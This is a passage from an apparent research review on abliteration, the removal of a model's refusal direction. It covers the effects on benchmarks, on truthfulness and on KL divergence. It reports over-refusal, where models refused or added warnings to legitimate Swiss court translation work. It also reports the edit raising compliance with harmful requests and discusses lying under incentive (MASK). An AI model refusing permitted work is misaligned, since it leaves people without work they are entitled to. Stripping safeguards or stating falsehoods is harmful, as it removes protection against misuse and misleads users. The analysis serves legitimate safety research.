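To see how both can be true, suppose a model adds a note of caution when its reading for doubt exceeds 5. A doubtful claim has a reading of 6 and a well-established one has a reading of 4. If both vectors extend 10 units along r̂ and the cosine is 0.2, ablation lowers each reading by 2, to 4 and 2. The model's later layers still use the threshold of 5, so the model stops adding the note to the doubtful claim. The readings are still 2 units apart, however, so a probe trained on the edited model could separate them with a threshold of 3. Successful probing therefore shows that the information is present,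 but not that the model uses it as before.

The formula gives only the direct effect on one reading. Later layers may amplify the change or compensate for it. Wollschläger and colleagues found that these layers can also change a component that was at right angles to the one removed.

### Harmless requests and the zero point

Ablation also shifts the activations for harmless requests, unless they already average zero along the refusal direction. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations are often far from zero. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant means the absence of refusal can correspond to a value other than zero.

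Their correction removes the component along r̂ and puts back the average component of harmless requests. If ν is the average vector for harmless requests, the corrected vector is

x″ = x − r̂(r̂·x) + r̂(r̂·ν).

In the earlier example with three numbers per token, r̂ was (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and ν extended 3 units along it. Plain ablation turned the harmful request (5, 2, 3) into (1, 0, −1). The corrected version then adds back 3 units along r̂, or (2, 1, 2), which gives (3, 1, 1). The request now extends as far along the refusal direction as an average harmless one. The harmless request (1, 5, 1) already extended 3 units, so the corrected version leaves it unchanged. Plain ablation would remove those 3 units, lowering the request's reading by 0.6 for a trait whose cosine with refusal is 0.2.

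Marshall and colleagues tested their approach on ten open models. The clearest evidence comes from an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made it produce gibberish, but with the corrected version it wrote coherent text. The researchers inspected the activations and found that plain ablation was too strong an intervention in this model but not in Llama 2, so the importance of the zero point varies between models. A transformer that still writes fluently after ablation could have changed in other ways, but the study measured refusal and did not test dispositions such as truthfulness.

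The usual weight edit includes no such correction, so abliterated models can respond differently to ordinary requests even if the refusal direction carries only refusal.

### Truthfulness and confidence

Applying the formula to truthfulness requires the cosine between the truthfulness direction and the refusal direction. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied both directions by comparing pretrained models with versions trained further. They mainly used Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

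For truthfulness, the researchers used simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and took the difference in means between true and false ones as the direction. It was nearly the same before and after fine-tuning. They also built a probe from the pretrained Llama model and applied it to the chat version. On six sets of statements, its accuracy was within 4 percentage points of that of a probe built from the chat version itself. Fine-tuning also barely changed where the models store facts.

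Removing the refusal direction measured in the pretrained model, however, only reduced the chat version's refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 95 percent, while removing the chat version's own direction reduced them to 1 percent. The 2024 finding was that harmful and harmless requests already differ, in pretrained models, along the chat models' refusal directions. The two results can both hold if the requests differ along several directions in the pretrained model, and fine-tuning links refusal to one other than the most prominent.

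Models thus seem to acquire their truthfulness direction in pretraining, while the refusal direction takes its final form in fine-tuning. The two are therefore unlikely to be the same, but their separate histories don't rule out a cosine similarity of 0.2. Du and colleagues compare each direction only with its counterpart in another version of the model, so their results don't settle how much the two overlap. Their truthfulness direction also concerns statements that a model reads, and a model that recognises a false statement may still write one.

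Less is known about confidence. Fine-tuned chat models tend to be more overconfident than pretrained ones, and Du and colleagues looked for the cause in "entropy neurons". These last-layer neurons spread out or concentrate the next-token probabilities without changing which token ranks first. Largely the same neurons did this before and after fine-tuning, so they cannot explain the difference in confidence. The study therefore did not find a mechanism that could be tested for overlap with refusal.

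### Damage from an imprecise direction

If another direction removes refusal with less damage, some of the original damage was avoidable. Wollschläger and colleagues made this comparison with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the scores of all seven models they tested. Removing the direction they had found by optimisation also lowered the scores, but by 40 percent less on average. The improvement ranged from about 10 percent in one Qwen model to about 60 percent in another. Removing either direction blocked refusal about equally well, so a weaker edit is unlikely to explain the difference.

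A natural explanation is that the difference in means is contaminated with a component related to truthfulness, which the optimised direction leaves out. But many directions control refusal, so the search may instead have found a different one that overlaps less with truthfulness. Either way, removing refusal doesn't have to cause all of the damage. The rest could come from a real link between refusal and truthfulness, or from remaining imprecision in the optimised direction.

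*Surgical Refusal Ablation* (Cristofano, 2026) measured the refusal direction's overlap with other abilities directly. In a Qwen model with 2 billion weights, the difference in means had a cosine of about −0.22 with a direction for logic and about 0.18 with one for coding, both close in size to the 0.2 of the worked example. Cristofano then subtracted the parts of the refusal direction that overlapped with several abilities and features of style. In a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the KL divergence on ordinary text was 2.088 after an edit with the original direction and 0.044 after one with the cleaned direction. The problem is less serious in some models. In a small model from another family, an edit with the original direction caused a divergence of only 0.097.

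These results are less certain than the size of the improvement suggests. Cristofano estimated each ability's direction from small sets of prompts, usually 10 to 15 on each side of the comparison. The measured concepts explained only about 3.5 percent of the variance in the 2-billion-weight model's refusal direction, yet the divergence in that model fell from 0.622 to 0.018. Cristofano also adjusted the strength of the edit and repeated it, so the cleaning may not account for the whole improvement. Cristofano tested how well the models predict text, including mathematics and code, but not whether their answers are true or useful.

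Cristofano's method also treats uncertainty about facts as part of refusal and does not protect it from removal. During repeated edits of the 2-billion-parameter model, the component related to deception shrank first, and the one related to uncertainty then became dominant. The model went from replying that it could not allow something to replying that it did not know. Such a cleaned edit could make a model less likely to admit ignorance while barely changing its predictions on ordinary text.

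## Knowledge, reasoning and helpfulness after the edit

An edit that removed only refusal would not change a model's scores on tests of ordinary ability. Arditi and colleagues gave the original and edited versions of 13 models the same standard tests, and most scores hardly changed.

### Scores on standard tests

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, and ARC of multiple-choice questions from school science. GSM8K contains school maths problems that take several steps to solve, and the model has to write out an answer. These are the percentages for the largest model in each family, before and after the edit:

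| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 |

For 11 of the 13 models, every score after the edit stayed within the 99 percent confidence interval of the original score, so chance could explain each difference. But MMLU scores fell in nine of the 13 models and GSM8K scores in ten. Across all 13, the average drop was 0.5 points on MMLU and 0.8 points on GSM8K. The edit may therefore cause a real decline that is too small to establish in any one model.

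The two exceptions were Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. Yi lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Qwen 7B lost 2.0 points on MMLU and fell from 48.1 to 41.8 percent on GSM8K, solving about one-eighth fewer problems than before. These losses occurred even though the researchers had chosen the model's refusal direction partly for having little effect on harmless requests.

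Arditi and colleagues ran these tests without chat templates, as a public leaderboard did at the time, so the models received each question as plain text to continue rather than as a user's request. Zhao and colleagues found that models refuse less often when the template tokens after a request are missing. If the refusal direction is also weaker in that setting, removing it changes less, and the tests understate the edit's effect in a conversation. Arditi and colleagues call every measure of quality they used "flawed in various ways".

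### Criminal cases at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court

A more recent study, *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026), tested the edit on work done at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, where staff use open models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings describe violent and sexual offences in detail, so the models sometimes refuse this work or add warnings to it. The researchers selected 100 of the most severe passages from public rulings, turned them into 5,200 requests for translations and summaries in four languages, and sent each request three times.

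Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, refused 6.8 percent of the requests and added a warning to 7.9 percent. It refused 13.6 percent of requests to translate passages into French but 1.9 percent of requests to translate the same passages into German. Models sometimes refused a request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another.

After abliteration, the model refused none of the requests, and warnings fell to 5.1 percent. Its scores fell by 0.7 points on MMLU and 0.2 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, rose by 0.5 points. Among the general tests, only TruthfulQA showed a large change, a drop of 7.1 points.

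Wuhrmann and colleagues also measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The original model refused nine of them (3.6 percent), and the edited model refused none. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 14.5 to 55.5 percent. A previously published edited version of the same model complied with 82.5 percent. So outside the court's own work, the original had little over-refusal to remove, and the edit mostly changed how the model responded to harmful requests.

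A system prompt gave part of the same benefit without changing the weights. The original model refused about half as often when the researchers told it in one sentence that it was an assistant at the court. They tried this once on each of 500 sampled requests and say it needs a larger test.

### Losses in arithmetic

The court study did not test mathematics, where other research has found the largest losses. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, applied several published tools to the same models. One tool searches automatically for a version of the edit that leaves few refusals and a low KL divergence. Two others make a single edit without searching. The GSM8K scores changed by these numbers of percentage points:

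| Model | Automatic search | Single edit, tool A | Single edit, tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | −4.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −18.8 | +1.5 | −0.4 |

GSM8K scores had a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of these changes could be chance, but Yi's fall from 70.9 to 52.1 percent is too large for that. Young ran each tool only once per model, and another search might have found a less damaging edit. The loss could come from a bad edit, the way the test scores answers, or a real link between refusal and mathematics.

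The other two tools left Yi's arithmetic score almost unchanged, which suggests that the automatic search's larger loss came from a bad edit. However, Young reports the number of remaining refusals only for the automatic search. If the other tools removed less refusal, their smaller losses are weaker evidence that an edit can remove refusal from Yi without damaging its arithmetic.

The quality of the edit also matters outside research, because many people use edits that nobody has optimised. *What does abliteration actually cost* examines an edited Qwen model with about 216,000 downloads, whose maker calls the method "crude". *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares several published edits of one Google model. One edited model lost 8.1 points on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, while another lost at most 2.0 points on any academic test. Both complied with more than 85 percent of harmful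 requests, so the gap in their scores probably doesn't come from one edit leaving much more refusal in place.

It is hard to tell from a description of the method which edit will do more damage. The Gemma edit with the larger losses changed 12 of the model's weight matrices, while the other changed 66. In Young's comparison of three tools, the one that damaged Yi was the most elaborate.

The scoring of answers could also account for part of Yi's loss. Young used strict matching, which gives no credit for a correct answer in an unexpected format. A model can also lose points by failing to finish its answer. The Gemma edit that lost 8.1 points on GPQA got stuck in loops of reasoning 24 percent of the time, yet its GSM8K score on the problems it answered was only 0.7 points below the original's 88.7 percent. If it got stuck on 24 percent of the GSM8K problems and each counted as wrong, its overall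 score would be about 67 percent. Unfinished solutions are no use to the user, but they don't show that the model has lost the ability to do arithmetic. The score on answered problems may overstate that ability, though, if the model tends to get stuck on the harder ones.

Formatting probably doesn't explain all of Yi's loss. The same edit lowered its MMLU score by 1.6 points and its HellaSwag score by 1.5, both more than chance would usually produce. Standard software scores these two tests by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer choices, so the layout of a written answer doesn't affect the score.

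Young suggests that the parts of a model that produce refusals may overlap with those that do mathematics. Cristofano's measurements give this some support, since the refusal direction in a small Qwen model overlapped with directions for logic and coding. But mild damage of any kind could also hurt arithmetic more than other abilities, because one wrong step can spoil a solution. If every GSM8K problem took five steps and Yi had the same chance of getting each one right, a drop in accuracy per step from about 93 to 88 percent would be enough to lower its score from 71 to 52 percent.

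*What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* proposes separating lost knowledge from changed output by comparing a model's answers with those of a probe before and after the edit. If the answers get worse but the probe does as well as before, the knowledge is still there. This works best for single facts and would be harder to apply to GSM8K, where a solution depends on a series of calculations. Young did not run such a test. Yi's loss most likely comes from general damage done by one particular edit, perhaps made worse by the strict scoring, because the score held up after edits with the other two tools, and the tool used for this edit also lowered Yi's scores on other tests.

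### KL divergence and what it misses

The tool that damaged Yi was designed to avoid damage, and it used KL divergence to do so. If the original model gives each possible next token *i* the probability *pᵢ*, and the edited model gives it *qᵢ*, the KL divergence is

KL = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*),

where the sum covers all tokens. The result is in units called nats. In their first-token check, Arditi and colleagues averaged it over 32 harmless requests and accepted a direction only if the result was below 0.1. The directions they chose for their 13 models scored between 0.014 and 0.092. Young also treats values below 0.1 as excellent.

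An average this low still leaves room for many changed answers. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" 55 percent of the time and "no" 45 percent of the time, and the edit reverses these probabilities. The KL divergence is

0.55 × ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.02 nats.

Many tests count the more probable answer as the model's answer, and by that rule it has changed from "yes" to "no". If this happens on one question in ten and nothing else changes, the average is 0.002 nats, a fiftieth of the limit that Arditi and colleagues used. Even if every answer flipped this way, the average would be only 0.02 nats, and the edit would still pass.

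A trivial change can also produce a high KL divergence. Suppose the original model begins 90 percent of its replies with "Sure" and 10 percent with "Here", and the edited model does the reverse. The divergence is then about 1.76 nats, although the rest of each reply may be just as good as before.

Young's results show that KL divergence can be a poor guide to the loss of a particular ability. After the automatic search, Mistral had the highest divergence (0.317) but lost almost nothing on GSM8K, while Yi (0.248) lost nearly 19 points. DeepSeek had the lowest divergence (0.043) and lost 4.5 points, although chance may account for some of that.

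KL divergence may be more informative for comparing edits of the same model. Among the Gemma 4 edits, the one that lost 8.1 points on GPQA had a KL divergence of 0.843, and the one with smaller losses had 0.087. A high value may therefore be a useful warning of benchmark losses, though a low value does not rule them out.

The choice of requests also limits the check. The vectors for ordinary requests, such as a recipe or a list of synonyms, probably have a smaller component along the refusal direction than those for questions about medicines, crime or conspiracy theories, so ablation should change them less. A check on ordinary requests could therefore miss changes in how the model handles sensitive but legitimate ones. A low value is even less reassuring when an automatic search chose the edit, because the search favours edits that do well on the requests used for the check, regardless of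 their effect on other requests.

The software that runs the model can also alter the result. In the 2026 study of older and newer releases, Young first measured KL divergences of 0.40 to 0.49 for five edited versions of a Gemma 2 model. With one setting changed in how the software computes attention, the same weights gave values of 0.07 to 0.11. Published edited models sometimes also differ from the originals in their chat template or number format, which can affect a comparison for reasons unrelated to refusal. Values from different studies are therefore comparable only if the models ran in the same way.

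### Fewer refusals or better answers

When people call an abliterated model more helpful, they may mean that it refuses fewer harmless requests or that its answers are better. A test score can mix the two, because most tests count a refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose a model refuses 20 percent of the questions in a test and gets 60 percent of the others right, for a score of 48 percent. If an edit removes the refusals and the model does equally well on the questions it used to refuse, the score rises to 60 percent, although the edit added no knowledge. If the edit also lowers accuracy to 50 percent on both groups of questions, the score still rises by 2 points, even though the model now does worse on the questions it already answered.

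Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, studied this problem in computer security, where legitimate requests often resemble requests for help with an attack. They gave small open models defensive tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code or explaining what a software patch fixes, and a separate set of requests for help with misuse. Removing the refusal direction while the models ran raised their average score on the defensive tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the share of misuse requests they complied with from 10% to 47%.

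Refusal was evidently not the main reason for the low scores. When the researchers trained some of the models on similar defensive tasks instead, the average score reached 0.87. However, the models had at most 3 billion weights, and the full prompt set contained only 30 defensive tasks and ten misuse requests. A more capable model that often refuses such tasks could gain more from the edit, because its refusals would be hiding more ability.

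The court study provides some evidence about answer quality. Three language models rated translations of the same passages by the original and the edited Llama, and the edited model's average ratings were 0.01 to 0.09 points lower on a five-point scale. The edit apparently did little to improve translations of passages the original would already translate, and may have made them very slightly worse. The clear gain for the court's staff was that the edited model translated passages the original refused.

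The summaries may have improved more. Wuhrmann and colleagues looked for sanitised summaries, which leave out or soften explicit details. A judge model flagged 12.3 percent of the original model's summaries as sanitised, compared with 3.7 percent of the edited model's. When the researchers read examples themselves, they found that the original sometimes omitted crucial facts about an offence that the edited model kept.

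They do not treat the two percentages as a main result, because the judge models agreed only moderately about which summaries were sanitised. The two models also wrote summaries of different lengths, and a longer summary has more room for detail. An IT specialist at the court, who tried the edited model informally, noticed that it was wordier. The edit may have reduced the model's tendency to leave out disturbing facts, or it may simply have made the model write more. Comparing summaries of equal length would help show which.

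These results suggest that people whose legitimate work often triggers refusals can get more done with an edited model. There is much less evidence that the edited model gives better answers to requests the original would have answered.

### Tests that ask for a single letter

Refusals distort a test score only if the model has a chance to refuse. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found that multiple-choice tests can remove most of that chance. They gave the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 a set of 3,668 four-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also asked the same questions without the answer options.

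The models refused many of the questions in open form but almost none in multiple-choice form. On the multiple-choice versions, they were about as accurate on the questions they tended to refuse in open form as on the rest, so those refusals did not indicate missing knowledge.

The instruction to reply with a single letter mattered more than the list of options. For questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the researchers measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", as nearly all its refusals did. This probability was about 0.5 with the options but no instruction about the format. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three wordings of the instruction had the same effect.

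The model's activations also varied with the question format. At the layer where the refusal direction was clearest, activations for the hazardous questions had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with that direction in open form and less than 0.04 in multiple-choice form. Harmless requests had a cosine of about 0.03, so the multiple-choice questions were almost the same as harmless requests along this direction.

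Epifantsev and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction left the probabilities of the multiple-choice answer letters essentially unchanged but made refusal of the open questions less likely. This is expected because the multiple-choice vectors have only a small component along the refusal direction, so ablation changes them little.

To test whether choosing a letter interferes with refusal, the researchers disabled ten attention heads that contributed strongly to the letter. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal opening rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect. The effect was much weaker in Qwen, and its refusals did not return, so the evidence for this mechanism comes from one model and one set of questions.

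Stable multiple-choice scores are still good evidence that an edited model has kept its knowledge, but they don't show whether it will answer the same question in an ordinary conversation, how much it will include or when it will stop. Many standard tests compare only the probabilities the model assigns to the available answers, so the model never has to write a reply. The Gemma edit that got stuck in loops could score well on such a test.

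## Truthfulness and honesty

Abliterated models usually keep their scores on knowledge tests but do worse on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues, Wollschläger and colleagues, and Wuhrmann and colleagues made a total of 21 before-and-after comparisons, and the TruthfulQA score fell in every one. The edited models may have lost knowledge, or they may repeat falsehoods more readily. The drop could also come from how the test converts probabilities into a score.

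### How TruthfulQA scoring works

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, in 2021. *TriEval* (2026) describes the questions as designed to make models state false information with confidence. One asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. Nothing much happens to them, but many people think it causes arthritis, and that false answer probably appears often in the human writing that models are trained to predict.

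In the free-form version, the model writes an answer and a judge decides whether the answer contains a false claim. "I have no comment" counts as truthful because it makes no claim, so researchers usually also score how informative the answers are. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) reports that 31.6 percent of answers from an early Meta model with 7 billion weights were truthful and 96.7 percent were informative.

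Arditi and colleagues used the settings of a public leaderboard, which relies on a multiple-choice version. Each question comes with several true and several false answers. The model doesn't see them side by side. The software computes the probability that the model would give each answer word for word, and the score is the share that belongs to the true ones:

score = P(true answers) / (P(true answers) + P(false answers)).

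If the true answers to a question have a total probability of 0.04 and the false ones 0.06, the score is 0.04/0.10, or 40 percent. If an edit changes the totals to 0.035 and 0.065, the score drops to 35 percent, even though the false answers were already more probable and the model's most probable answer may not have changed. So an average of 50 percent doesn't mean a model would answer half the questions correctly, nor does a drop of 5 points mean it would get 5 percent more wrong. In other versions, such as the one in *TriEval*, the model chooses a letter, and those scores are not comparable with these.

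### The drop in three studies

The main text of the 2024 paper gives results for the largest model in each family, which lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. The appendix covers all 13 models. Every one of them lost points, up to 5.9, and the average loss was 3.2, compared with 0.5 on MMLU. These are the losses in all three studies, with the models in each family in order of size:

| Study | Family | Billions of weights | Points lost |
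|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Qwen | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | 4.6, 3.7, 2.5, 1.4 |
| | Yi | 6, 34 | 5.9, 3.5 |
| | Gemma | 2, 7 | 5.4, 2.4 |
| | Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | 3.7, 1.4, 1.0 |
| | Llama 3 | 8, 70 | 3.4, 2.3 |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | 8.0, 8.3 |
| | Llama 3 | 8 | 4.1 |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 1.5, 3, 7, 14 | 3.6, 3.0, 4.4, 7.5 |
| Wuhrmann and colleagues | Llama 3.3 | 70 | 7.1 |

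The problem doesn't consistently shrink as models get larger. In the 2024 study, the larger model lost less in every family. In later results, however, the largest Qwen 2.5 model lost the most in its family, the two Gemma 2 models lost about the same, and the 70-billion-weight model at the Swiss court fell from 71.5 to 64.4 percent, about three times the loss of the Llama 3 model of the same size.

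The studies edited their models in different ways, which may explain some of the variation. The test software also affects the scores. For the unedited Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, Wollschläger and colleagues measured 52.8 percent, and Arditi and colleagues measured 51.7 percent. This 1.1-point difference is as large as the smallest loss in the table, so comparisons are most reliable within one study.

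A fourth study, *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026), compared abliteration with two ways of training a model to comply with harmful requests. It tested truthfulness, social bias and ethical judgement in a Qwen 2.5 and a Llama 3.1 model. Training the models to imitate harmful replies did the most damage in both. Abliteration generally did an intermediate amount of damage, which differed between the two model families.

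### Whether chance could explain it

A score from 817 questions has a margin of error, because another 817 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. If each question is marked right or wrong and a model gets a share p right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/817), which is 1.75 percentage points at p = 0.5. A 99 percent interval then extends 2.58 standard errors, or about 4.5 points, each way.

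By this standard, most of the losses could be noise if each model is considered alone. Seven of the 21 are larger than 4.5 points, with three in each of the first two studies and the one at the court. Arditi and colleagues' claim that 11 of their models stayed within 99 percent intervals on every test can't be right for TruthfulQA, where Yi 6B, Gemma 2B and Qwen 1.8B fell by more than 4.5 points. Their version of the test also gives partial scores between 0 and 1, which vary less than right-or-wrong marks with the same average, so the intervals should be narrower than 4.5 points.

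The original and edited models answered the same questions, so comparing them only on the questions where they differ is a better test than using the interval around one score. A drop of 2.4 points is about 20 questions. On a version with right-or-wrong marks, the edited model might get 30 questions wrong that the original got right, and 10 right that the original got wrong. If the edit had no real effect, changes in the two directions would be about equally common, and the difference of 20 would have a standard error of √(30 + 10), or about 6.3. The drop would be more than three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. But the same net loss could come from 110 changes for the worse and 90 for the better. The standard error would then be √200, or about 14, and the drop could plausibly be due to chance. The total scores don't show how many questions changed in each direction, so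 they can't distinguish these cases.

The consistency across models is stronger evidence than any single drop. If the 13 models were independent and each was equally likely to gain or lose, the chance of all 13 losing would be 1 in 8,192. But they come from five families, and models in a family share much of their training data and their developer's approach to fine-tuning. The same team also edited all of them by the same procedure, using the same requests to find the direction. If each family counted as one trial, the chance would be 1 in 32.

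Chance is a poor explanation for the losses, because the later studies found mostly larger ones using newer models, other requests and partly different methods. But they used the same 817 questions from TruthfulQA. If the wording of those questions happens to make edited models look worse, repeating the test on more models will give the same misleading result.

### Why the scores might fall

Arditi and colleagues suggest that the test comes close to topics that models refuse, since its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. Their example is a question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 with 8 billion weights began by correcting the premise. The edited version said there was no definitive proof, but then gave reasons governments might not acknowledge "the truth", such as fear of panic. Edited models don't always accept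 a false premise. When the researchers asked an edited Llama 3 with 70 billion weights for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it replied that there was none and listed evidence that the Earth is round.

If this suggestion is right, scores should fall mainly in the sensitive categories and hardly at all on questions about proverbs or nutrition. Testing this requires scores by category. Even a clear result would be better evidence of where scores fall than of why, since a model that no longer refuses to discuss conspiracy theories could still describe them accurately.

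In the free-form version, the loss of refusals could lower the score by itself. Suppose a model declines 10 percent of the questions, and each refusal counts as truthful. If the edited model answers those questions and gets 40 percent of them wrong, its truthfulness score falls by 4 percentage points, even if it does as well as before on the rest. The multiple-choice scores can't fall in this way, because the model can't decline to answer.

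The multiple-choice format may also make a score hard to interpret, but one trick for guessing the answers can't explain the drop in the 2024 study. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules about the answer options could beat chance by a wide margin with the question hidden. Several false options often say nearly the same thing, so the odd one out tends to be true. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. A model that got worse at such tricks could lose points without becoming any less truthful. But spotting the odd one out requires seeing the options together, and the leaderboard's software presents them separately.

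The wording of individual answers is a more serious problem. Popular falsehoods are often short and familiar, while true answers tend to be more guarded, so an edit that made a model favour common phrases would lower its truthfulness score. Arditi and colleagues have some evidence against such a general shift. They measured how well the models predicted ordinary web text, using the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the actual next token. For Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, this average rose only slightly after the edit, from 2.348 to 2.362. A stricter test would compare true and false answers of equal length and familiarity.

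That check would miss a narrower shift in wording. The true answer to a TruthfulQA question is often a denial, such as "nothing happens", "there is no evidence" or "no such law exists". Zhao and colleagues found that subtracting the refusal direction pushed models from "No" towards "Certainly", even when "No" was correct. Removing the direction could therefore make denials of every kind less likely. An easy test is to use questions where the true answer is "yes" and the misconception is a denial. If removal makes denials less likely, the edited model should do better than the original on these questions. A real loss of truthfulness would lower its score both on these and on questions where the true answer is a denial.

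A general loss of knowledge doesn't explain the results well, because the edited model's score fell ten times as much on TruthfulQA as on MMLU. The model could still have lost something more specific, such as the association between a popular misconception and its correction. If so, it should also get those facts wrong when asked neutral questions that don't suggest the misconception.

The remaining possibility is that the edited model still has the facts but is more likely to state falsehoods. *Inference-Time Intervention* makes this plausible by showing that a model's truthfulness can change substantially while its weights stay the same. The researchers used half of a set of questions to find directions related to truthfulness, then shifted the model's activations along them while it answered the other half. The share of true answers rose from 31.6 to 54.5 percent, and 93.3 percent of the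 answers were still informative. Shifting activations can't teach a model new facts, so the original model must have been stating many falsehoods that it had the information to avoid. A different change to the activations could make a model less truthful, and removing the refusal direction might do so if it overlaps with a direction for truthfulness.

Llama 2's default system prompt forbids harmful content and also tells the model to explain what is wrong with a question that makes no factual sense, and not to share false information when it doesn't know the answer. Training a model to follow such instructions together could tie the correction of false premises to refusal. Arditi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model to drop its safeguards also lowered its TruthfulQA accuracy. Since that study didn't use directional ablation, it is some evidence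 that the loss isn't specific to directional ablation.

An imprecise direction explains part of the drop, since the optimised direction that Wollschläger and colleagues found does less damage. But removing that direction still lowered the scores of all seven of their models, by between 1.8 and 4.4 points. Several of these causes could contribute at once, and their shares could differ between models.

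### Comparing a probe with the answers

A model may score lower on truthfulness after the edit because it has lost knowledge or because it states falsehoods more readily. Comparing its answers with a probe for true statements, before and after the edit, can help separate these causes, because only lost knowledge should make the probe less accurate.

A post submitted to an online forum in July 2026 reported one attempt at this comparison. The forum rejected it under a rule against writing produced with the help of language models. The work has not been peer reviewed, and the experimenters edited each model only once, so the results are at most a lead for others to check. In a Qwen model, the probe's accuracy was 0.873 before the edit and 0.867 after it, while the share of free-form answers containing a falsehood rose from 18.6 to 30.6 percent. That share rose from 42.2 to 47.7 percent in a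 Llama model and did not rise in a Gemma model.

The post interprets this as intact knowledge combined with a greater readiness to state falsehoods. The figures fit that reading, but they also fit other explanations, such as longer answers. An answer counted as false if it contained at least one false statement, so a wordier model would score worse even if each of its statements were as reliable as before. Suppose that 4 percent of a model's statements are false, independently of each other. An answer with five statements would then contain a falsehood 18.5 percent of the time, and one with nine statements 30.7 percent of the time. That increase almost exactly matches the change in Qwen. Abliterated models may well be wordier, as the IT specialist at the Swiss court noticed. Measuring the share of all statements that are false would remove this problem.

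The probe's result is ambiguous too. If true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be more guarded than false ones, a probe can do well by detecting an answer's style, and it might still do well after an edit that damaged the model's knowledge of the facts. A more convincing test would train the probe on one set of facts and test it on another, using true and false statements that differ only in a name or a date.

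Kabir and Tiganj tested a related separation for harm instead of facts. They asked their models to rate how far a harmful request violated a safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much harmful guidance it sought. The abliterated Llama's ratings stayed close to the original's, near the top of the scale, although it complied with such requests when it received them directly. It could evidently still identify and report harm in requests it complied with. The abliterated Qwen gave lower ratings than the original. It may have become worse at recognising harm, or it may have recognised harm as well as before but reported it less often. Ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

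A model may also have no internal sign that it is making something up. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to one small model. Refusal corresponded to several features of polite, hedging and apologetic language, but the researchers found no feature that marked confabulation (inventing an answer). The autoencoder may have missed one, and the result comes from a single model. If it is typical, though, some of an edited model's false answers are guesses that nothing in the model marks as false, and it would be wrong to say the model knows better.

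None of these studies settles whether abliteration makes models less truthful. A better test would ask the original and edited models about the same facts, using both neutral questions and questions based on misconceptions, count false statements individually, and repeat the edit several times per model. It would also include copies with a random direction removed instead of the refusal direction. If the TruthfulQA scores of those copies fell as much, the drop would have little to do with refusal.

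### Honesty under pressure to lie

TruthfulQA can't measure honesty, because it provides no independent evidence of what a model represents as true. The MASK benchmark (Ren et al., 2025) gets this evidence by prompting the model twice about the same factual proposition. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025), a neutral prompt draws out what the model takes to be true, and a second prompt gives it an incentive to say something false. MASK scores the model by comparing the two replies.

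Suppose a company recalled its car seats last year, and a model says so when asked neutrally. If the same model denies the recall when told to act as the company's press officer, its statement is dishonest. TruthfulQA would penalise a model that wrongly denied the recall in both settings, but MASK would not.

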